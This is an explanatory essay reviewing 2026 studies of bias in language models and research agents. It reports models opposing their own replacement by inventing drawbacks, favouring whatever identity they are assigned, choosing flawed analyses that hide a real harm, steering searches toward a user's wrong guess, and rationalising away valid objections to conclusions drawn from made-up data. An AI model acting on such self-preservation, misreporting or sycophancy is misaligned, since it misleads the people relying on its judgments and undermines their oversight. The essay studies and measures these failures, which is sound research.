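The most natural way to test whether a model has motives of its own is to give it evidence about itself. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company had to decide whether to replace one AI system with another. The newer system's average score across several benchmarks was up to 5 percentage points higher. Each of 23 models judged the same scores twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor.

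Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model opposed the upgrade in the first role and supported it in the second. Random answers would produce this reversal 25 percent of the time. The rate was 77 percent for Qwen3-30B without reasoning and 61 percent for GPT-5.2, but only 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random answers would produce the opposite reversal just as often, but they found it extremely rare, so chance doesn't explain the high rates.

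When cast as the system facing replacement, models often invented drawbacks to switching, which they dismissed when cast as the successor. When the same models judged the systems as outsiders, their choices were closer to those they made as the successor, so most of the distortion came from resisting replacement. Reasoning usually reduced the distortion. Qwen3-8B reversed its choice between roles 86 percent of the time without reasoning and 42 percent with it.

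The reversals were most common when the newer system was less than 2 points better. This fits Kunda's prediction of more bias when the evidence is ambiguous. But a constant preference for the role's side would produce the same pattern even if the model gave each benchmark its proper weight, because the preference would change the choice only when the scores were close. The experiment records only choices, so it can't distinguish such a preference from biased weighing of the scores.

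A low rate of reversal doesn't guarantee good judgment either. In another test with real product names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to be replaced, even by models with lower scores. It may have been deferring to the challenger instead of weighing the benchmarks.

Other experiments changed only the name assigned to a model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash that didn't reliably identify themselves. A line at the start of the prompt gave each model its real name or a competitor's. The models then rated security software, the safety of a medical chatbot, and job candidates who had praised one AI model over another. The table shows some of GPT-4o's average ratings on a seven-point scale.

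| Product | Told it is ChatGPT | Told it is Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Security software using GPT | 5.74 | 5.60 |
| Security software using Gemini | 5.62 | 5.88 |
| Medical chatbot using GPT | 4.77 | 4.57 |
| Medical chatbot using Gemini | 4.61 | 5.12 |

In 20 of 24 such comparisons, the models favoured whatever matched their assigned name. They also favoured the matching developer. When GPT-4o sorted good and bad words between OpenAI and Google, 98 percent of its choices favoured OpenAI under the name ChatGPT, compared with 10 percent under the name Gemini. Models given the name of an invented AI preferred its invented developer too.

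Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-playing, partly because telling the models to be neutral barely changed their ratings. That argument has the same weakness here as it did for political personas. Better evidence is that models also linked good words with "me" when the prompt gave them no identity. But the same association is common in people's writing, so a model could learn it without having any self-interest. If the models had a lasting self-interest, they should also have kept favoring their real developer, but one line of text shifted their preference to a competitor.

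Some apparent favouritism is due to uncertainty. Earlier studies found that models acting as judges prefer their own answers, even wrong ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) checked how often the same judges also voted for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference.

Models also describe themselves favourably. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), they reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Their answers about themselves predicted their actual behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general did, so the difference probably didn't come from self-knowledge. Post-training could easily teach a model to describe itself this way.

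None of these experiments measures how much evidence about a model's own worth, future or developer changes its beliefs. Thaler's median test could. An experimenter could ask a model for its median estimate of how many of a set of programming tasks its developer's next model will complete, then check whether it trusts a message that the true number is higher more than a message that it is lower. The test could then be repeated after giving the model a competitor's name. If the model now gave extra trust to good news about the competitor instead, the prompt would have supplied the preference. If it still gave extra trust to good news about its real developer, and the medians were accurate, that would be much better evidence that the model has a motive of its own.

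## How agents search for evidence and when they stop

In most experiments on models' beliefs, the experimenter picks the evidence and the model only has to judge it. An agent also decides what to test, which analysis to run, which documents to open and when it has enough evidence.

### Choosing a test

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and told them the three fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, hear whether each one fitted, and announce the rule when they thought they knew it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit the hidden rule, but they would fit many other rules too. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is wrong, because that triple fits the hidden rule but breaks the suspected one.

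Twenty-one people eventually announced the correct rule, but only six did so on their first attempt. Those six had proposed an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among people whose first announcement was wrong.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of the task to eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran both with and without extended reasoning. Each game began with a triple that fitted the hidden rule and three others. The model then spent 45 rounds alternating between guessing the rule and testing a triple. Every model mostly tested triples that fitted its current guess. By the published ratios, these made up 58 to 88 percent of tests, depending on the model. The models discovered 6 to 73 percent of the rules.

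A test that fits the guess can still be useful because, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987, it can refute a guess that is too broad. If someone suspects "increasing numbers" when the rule is "increasing by two", trying 1, 5, 9 shows that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules were mostly broad, but the measure doesn't track success closely. In the three Qwen3 models, extended reasoning raised the share of fitting tests from 58–74 percent to 84–88 percent, yet the models discovered 8 to 15 percentage points more of the rules.

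Jhaveri and colleagues report that two instructions borrowed from psychology raised the average share of rules discovered from 42 to 56 percent. One instruction is to pick a property of the model's last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. The other is to find two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The reported figures match the average for the six models that reasoned first. Among the other five, the opposites instruction raised success only from 19 to 25 percent, and the two-rule instruction lowered it to 13 percent.

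The gains resemble those people made when they considered the opposite result, and probably have more than one cause. The reasoning model QwQ-32B rose from 50 to 59 percent with the opposites instruction, although its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests barely changed.

The researchers then trained Qwen3 models on tests the models had proposed under the opposites instruction, and removed the instruction. The models discovered more rules than before. They also improved on the Blicket test, in which a model works out which objects switch on a machine, though less than when they were given the instruction directly. On competition mathematics, where a model got up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B's final accuracy rose from 33 to 60 percent on one set of problems and from 30 to 40 percent on another, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy hardly changed.

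A model has little reason to want or dread any particular rule about numbers, so motivated avoidance is an unlikely cause of the one-sided testing. The association that Herd described would be enough to explain it, since a guess brings to mind the triples that fit it. The task also provides little information about how models weigh evidence, because a model that tests only fitting triples may still drop its guess as soon as one of them turns out to break the rule.

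### Choosing an analysis

A set of data can support opposite conclusions depending on how someone analyses it, which gives a prior belief more opportunity to influence the conclusion. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents such data and changed only the labels. In the medical task, an agent received records of 20,000 invented patients and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled as COVID-19 vaccination, an unnamed "exposure X" or regular alcohol use.

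To measure the agents' priors, Yang asked them which of two claims was more likely to be true, using 162 comparisons per topic with varied wording and order. On the cancer topic, all four agents ranked alcohol as the most likely cause and vaccination as the least likely. The other topics were fraud in an election (in the United States, country X or Venezuela) and an attack on an island (by China on Taiwan, state A on state B, or Turkey on Cyprus). Each agent ran five times on every combination of three labels and ten versions of each data set, for 1,800 runs in total. The comparisons show which claim an agent finds more likely but not how probable it finds either, so we can't use them to work out how far its conclusions should differ.

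In the medical data, the exposure was harmful. The correct analysis adjusts for differences between patients that existed before the exposure, and shows that the exposure multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.8 to 1.9. A flawed analysis also adjusts for doctor visits and medicines recorded afterwards. An exposure that makes people ill also makes them visit the doctor more, so comparing only people with equal numbers of visits hides part of the harm.

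Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 judged alcohol harmful more often than the vaccine, by 84, 70 and 88 percentage points respectively. They also leaned toward the more likely claim on elections and attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts hardly depended on the labels, except in the election task.

The same data can justify different verdicts. Suppose a result like this is ten times more likely if the exposure causes cancer than if it doesn't. A reader who starts with a probability of 0.95 that alcohol causes cancer should end at 0.995 and answer yes, while one who starts at 0.01 for the vaccine should end at 0.09 and answer no.

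Yang therefore looked at how the agents reached their verdicts, and ran 600 more trials on medical data in which the exposure had no effect. The correct analysis of these data finds no harm, but a flawed one can make the exposure look harmful. The table shows how many commands an agent ran after it first fitted the correct analysis, and how often it chose a flawed analysis as its final one. Each cell gives the figure for alcohol, then the one for the vaccine.

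| Agent | Further commands, harmful exposure | Chose flawed analysis, harmful exposure | Further commands, harmless exposure | Chose flawed analysis, harmless exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.08 / 4.48 | 6% / 66% | 1.65 / 1.52 | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.96 / 19.24 | 0% / 8% | 17.56 / 14.24 | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.92 / 4.18 | 40% / 72% | 3.67 / 3.22 | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.98 / 5.18 | 0% / 0% | 4.80 / 5.14 | 0% / 0% |

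Yang interprets the extra commands as motivated reasoning, because agents kept working when a result contradicted their prior. But surprise alone could explain them, since an agent that finds an unexpected harm has good reason to check its work. Extra checking is also the opposite of avoiding evidence, although people in Ditto and Lopez's experiment also checked more after a bad test-strip result. When the exposure was harmless, the unexpected result was that alcohol had no effect, and the difference nearly disappeared for two agents. Claude ran 0.13 more commands for alcohol than for the vaccine, and GLM-5.2 ran 0.45 more.

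The choice of final analysis is better evidence. Claude chose the flawed analysis in 66 percent of vaccine runs when it hid a real harm, and in none when it would have shown a false one. Claude's choice seems to have depended on the answer the analysis gave. If Claude had adjusted for doctor visits only because people who see doctors often are more likely both to get vaccinated and to get a diagnosis, it would have made the same adjustment in both sets of data.

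The reversal is only partial. If agents favour whichever analysis gives the expected answer, they should choose the flawed one when it makes alcohol look harmful. GLM-5.2 did so in ten of 50 runs and Gemini in six, but Claude never did. GLM-5.2 also chose the flawed analysis in 40 percent of alcohol runs when it worked against the expected answer, which means that much of its use of that analysis was ordinary error.

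In some agents, the choice of analysis does not account for most of the difference in verdicts either. Gemini chose the flawed analysis in only 8 percent of vaccine runs, which can explain at most 8 points of its 70-point gap. With the harmless exposure, Claude reported nearly the same average odds ratio under every label, yet it found harm in 24 percent of alcohol runs and in no vaccine runs. Its prior apparently affected the verdict but not the analysis, as it would for someone who follows Bayes' rule.

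It is worse for an agent to choose its analysis based on its prior, because the person who receives the result can't see that this happened. A doctor who doubts that vaccines cause cancer would take a reassuring odds ratio as new evidence and become more confident. If the agent picked that analysis because it had the same doubt, the doctor would be counting the doubt twice.

Yang's definition of motivated reasoning requires only that an agent favour a conclusion its prior supports, whether or not it wants that conclusion. The results look more like an effect of expectation than of a preference for good news. When the exposure was harmless, Claude, Gemini and GLM-5.2 wrongly blamed alcohol more often than exposure X, by 12, 20 and 22 points, although no harm would have been better news. However, post-training may have taught models to warn people about drinking and to be wary of vaccine scares,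 and a learned preference for responsible-sounding answers would produce the same pattern.

Clearer instructions reduced the effect. In the harmful version, GLM-5.2 blamed alcohol in every run but originally blamed the vaccine in only 12 percent. The vaccine figure rose to 28 percent when the model was told to estimate the exposure's total effect, and to 46 percent when the data description also made clear that the visits and medicines came after the exposure. The instructions seem to have corrected the analysis more than the verdict, since the gap between the average odds ratios for alcohol and the vaccine shrank by nearly two thirds, from 0.41 to 0.15, while the gap in verdicts shrank by about two fifths.

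An agent can be consistent without such help. Yang found that GPT-5.6 Sol often applied a fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results. But it still wrongly blamed the harmless exposure in 26 to 40 percent of runs, depending on the label, more often than Claude did under any label.

### Small differences that accumulate

Yang's agents could stop at any point, which makes it hard to see when their analyses began to diverge. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) fixed the number of steps. Its agents studied whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, using survey data that 42 human research teams had already analysed. A prompt gave each agent a view for or against immigration and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, with access to its earlier results, and then chose one of the hundred to report.

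In the first round, agents with opposite views got nearly the same results. The gap between their results widened over the following rounds and again when they chose what to report. The gap in reported results was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposite views. A smaller gap appeared even when the data were shuffled so that immigration had no relation to attitudes.

The agents' notes suggest how this happened. Two agents saw almost the same negative estimate in an early round. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and planned an analysis to remove them. Both responses are defensible, but only the second leads to more searching. Herd described this kind of compounding in people.

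Reviewing the final reports would not catch it. An AI reviewer passed 86 percent of the reported analyses, and Miao and colleagues counted only those in their results. The agents may have been imitating partisan researchers, as with other assigned identities. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found that changing the persona shifted the share of runs that supported a hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points on identical data.

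Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found no such shift in a similar experiment, reported in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They gave the same immigration question to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. A prompt describing an anti-immigration researcher changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or verdicts. Explicitly telling Claude Code to look for support for the hypothesis raised the share of runs that supported it from 10 to 90 percent, but its estimates barely changed.

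Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Miao and colleagues made each agent report a single analysis, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the estimates an agent produced, which would hide any bias in choosing among them. But that can't explain why only one group of agents drifted while exploring. The studies also used different models, and nobody has run both procedures on the same model.

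### Choosing what to read

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models as search agents on questions about invented people and events, so that knowledge from training couldn't help. Each question came with 19 to 29 short documents. The agent searched them by keyword, saw three results at a time with a few words from each, and decided which to open.

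In one experiment, the first page of results listed a document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. Putting the misleading document first instead of the correct one made nine of the ten models choose the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. The tenth model had too many missing responses to judge.

The effect of document order differed between models. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it also opened the correct document, and in 43 percent of the trials where it didn't. Its errors came from not reading the correct document. MiniMax M2.5 opened the correct document in most trials but still gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of those.

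The order effect mostly vanished when Xiao and Yu put all the relevant documents in the prompt at once. Only Qwen3-Next still showed an effect, of 7.5 points. The agents no longer had to use one of their three actions to open a document, so none could miss the correct one. Three of the five relevant documents also supported the right answer and two the wrong one, whereas the first page of results had shown one of each. A slight preference for whatever comes first can decide the answer when the evidence is evenly split, but is less likely to do so when most of the documents support the other answer. Some models also avoided the wrong answer by refusing to choose, as GLM-5 did in about two thirds of these trials.

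This fits Pilgrim and colleagues' prediction that a bias due to forgetting should shrink when a reader sees everything together. It doesn't test that prediction, because the agents that searched had often read different documents.

An agent's earlier searches could also keep it on an unproductive path. Xiao and Yu began some conversations with ten unproductive searches, and others with ten searches of the same length on unrelated documents. Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line of search in 87 percent of trials after the unrelated searches, but in 23.5 percent after the unproductive ones. The drop was between 4 and 17 percentage points in seven other models, and MiniMax showed none.

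When the prompt summarised the same dead-end searches as notes, calling them the model's own work rather than a previous assistant's made no detectable difference to how much the model persisted. The models were therefore not persisting to avoid admitting a mistake, as a person might. Gemma, however, defended a visible answer only when the answer was its own. The difference may be that an answer commits its author to a position, while a list of searches suggests the next search whoever wrote it.

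A user's mistaken guess could also misdirect the search. In these trials the user named a wrong answer and added, "I'm not sure — can you check?" Accuracy fell by 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 43.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster version. Three Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

GPT-5.6 Sol's errors came almost entirely from how it searched. When the user suggested a name, the share of its queries containing that name rose from 15 to 68 percent, and a keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it. Sol found evidence for the right answer in 35 percent of these trials, compared with 76 percent when the user made no guess. But in the 66 trials where it opened such evidence, it never adopted the user's answer. An agent that looks nearly unbiased when it analyses a fixed set of data can therefore reach a biased conclusion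 when it has to find the evidence itself.

Searching for the suggested name is a natural way to check a guess, so we can't tell from these queries whether the agent was acting to please the user, treating the user's guess as reliable or just following the wording. When Xiao and Yu asked the models to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Testing the agents with a search tool that ignores the suggested name would show how much of the loss came from the wording of the queries.

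An instruction to search for evidence against the leading answer raised Sol's accuracy by 40 points, recovering nearly all it had lost. The same instruction led MiniMax to open more of the contrary evidence but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening hardly any more contrary evidence, so it must have made better use of the evidence it was already reading. Finding contrary evidence and weighing it properly are separate abilities, and an instruction can improve one without improving the other.

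In a longer search, each document can change what the agent looks for next. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a public research agent six times on each of 36 debate questions, three times with supporting documents ranked first and three times with opposing documents first. They paired each run with one from the other order that began with the same query. By the fourth search, the queries had diverged in 64 percent of the pairs. This doesn't show that the agent favored agreeing evidence, since searching for the other side would also make the queries diverge.

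### Evidence that agents collect and never use

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on scientific tasks in eight fields. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution. Claude labelled each step in a sample of the reasoning traces as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgment, and marked how the steps depended on each other. The agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of traces and revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26 percent.

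Both figures sound worse than they are. The 68 percent is the share of traces in which the agent left at least some of the evidence it collected unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Under the labelling rules, every response from a tool also counted as evidence, presumably including routine messages. The 26 percent is a share of all traces, including those where nothing contradicted the agent's first hypothesis and it had no reason to revise it.

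Several findings suggest that agents leave evidence unused more through neglect than through bias. They did so most often in procedural tasks, at 82 percent of traces, and least often in hypothesis-driven ones, at 60 percent. We would expect the reverse if agents ignored evidence to protect a hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues also found that agents committed to a hypothesis on one-sided support in only 6 to 13 percent of traces, depending on the model. Claude left evidence unused in 81 percent of its traces, but it also revised a belief after a refutation in 41 percent, more often than any other model. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rates of both, at 35 and 13 percent respectively.

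Agents could still be neglecting evidence selectively. Testing this would require comparing how often they use results that agree with their current hypothesis with how often they use results that contradict it. The labelled traces already mark contradictions, so they might be enough for a first attempt. Agents left a contradiction unresolved in 8 to 24 percent of traces, but there is no comparable figure for results that agree with the hypothesis.

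Some agents notice contrary evidence and argue it away. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro concluded, from data it had made up, that no model could exceed 85 percent accuracy at a task. The agent asked whether its invented data might be harder than real data, called this plausible, and dismissed it for three reasons that didn't address the point. It had earlier made an easier version of the data, which produced 100 percent accuracy. This behavior resembles what Kunda describes in people, who need a reasonable-looking justification for the conclusion they prefer. One run can't show how common the behavior is, or whether the agent would have accepted equally poor reasons for dropping its conclusion.

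### Deciding when to stop

An agent can judge its evidence correctly and still fail to act on that judgment. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs. After each result, they asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. The agents called the irrelevant results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, yet most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7 percent of questions.

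Claude Haiku 4.5 would often have been right if it had stopped searching and answered. It reached five useless results on each of 284 questions and chose to answer only one of those questions at that point. When the researchers made it answer then, it got 114 right.

Showing the agents a running count of their useless results didn't make them use it to decide when to stop. When the smaller models were told how many actions they had left, they answered on the last one, and doubling the limit moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth with no gain in accuracy. The method that worked for every model was a program that read the agent's own judgments and, after five useless results, allowed it only to answer. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence without prompting.

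These agents recognised the problem and had no conclusion to defend, so neither salience nor avoidance explains why they persisted. GPT-5-mini did something similar with invented creatures when it labelled a fact as weakening a claim and then repeated the claim.

Other agents stop searching too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a benchmark called SeekBench, in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 percent of runs. This is the danger raised in an objection to Herd's forecast, that rewarding only the final answer would teach agents not to check. But stopping early is confirmation bias only if agents do it more readily after finding evidence that agrees with what they already believe. In experiments with two small open models, Xiao and colleagues measured how an agent's own choices changed the average direction of the evidence it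 read. When they repeated a question, the effect of choosing documents was fairly similar, with a correlation of about 0.68 between runs. The correlation for the effect of choosing when to stop was about 0.10, so stopping had little consistent effect on which side the evidence favoured.

Even a tendency to stop after favourable evidence need not bias the agent's own belief. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 0.8 for the claim about small classes and stops once it is 90 percent sure either way. A favourable study raises the probability to 0.92, and it stops. An unfavourable one lowers it to 0.57, and it keeps reading. If it weighs each study correctly, its final probability is still right on average, because the runs that continue make up for the ones that ended early. A reader of its report may still be misled if they count the studies it cites and find only favourable ones. An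 experimenter looking for bias should therefore record how confident the agent is when it stops. An agent applies a double standard if it stops at 0.85 when the evidence supports its initial belief but requires 0.95 before accepting the opposite conclusion.
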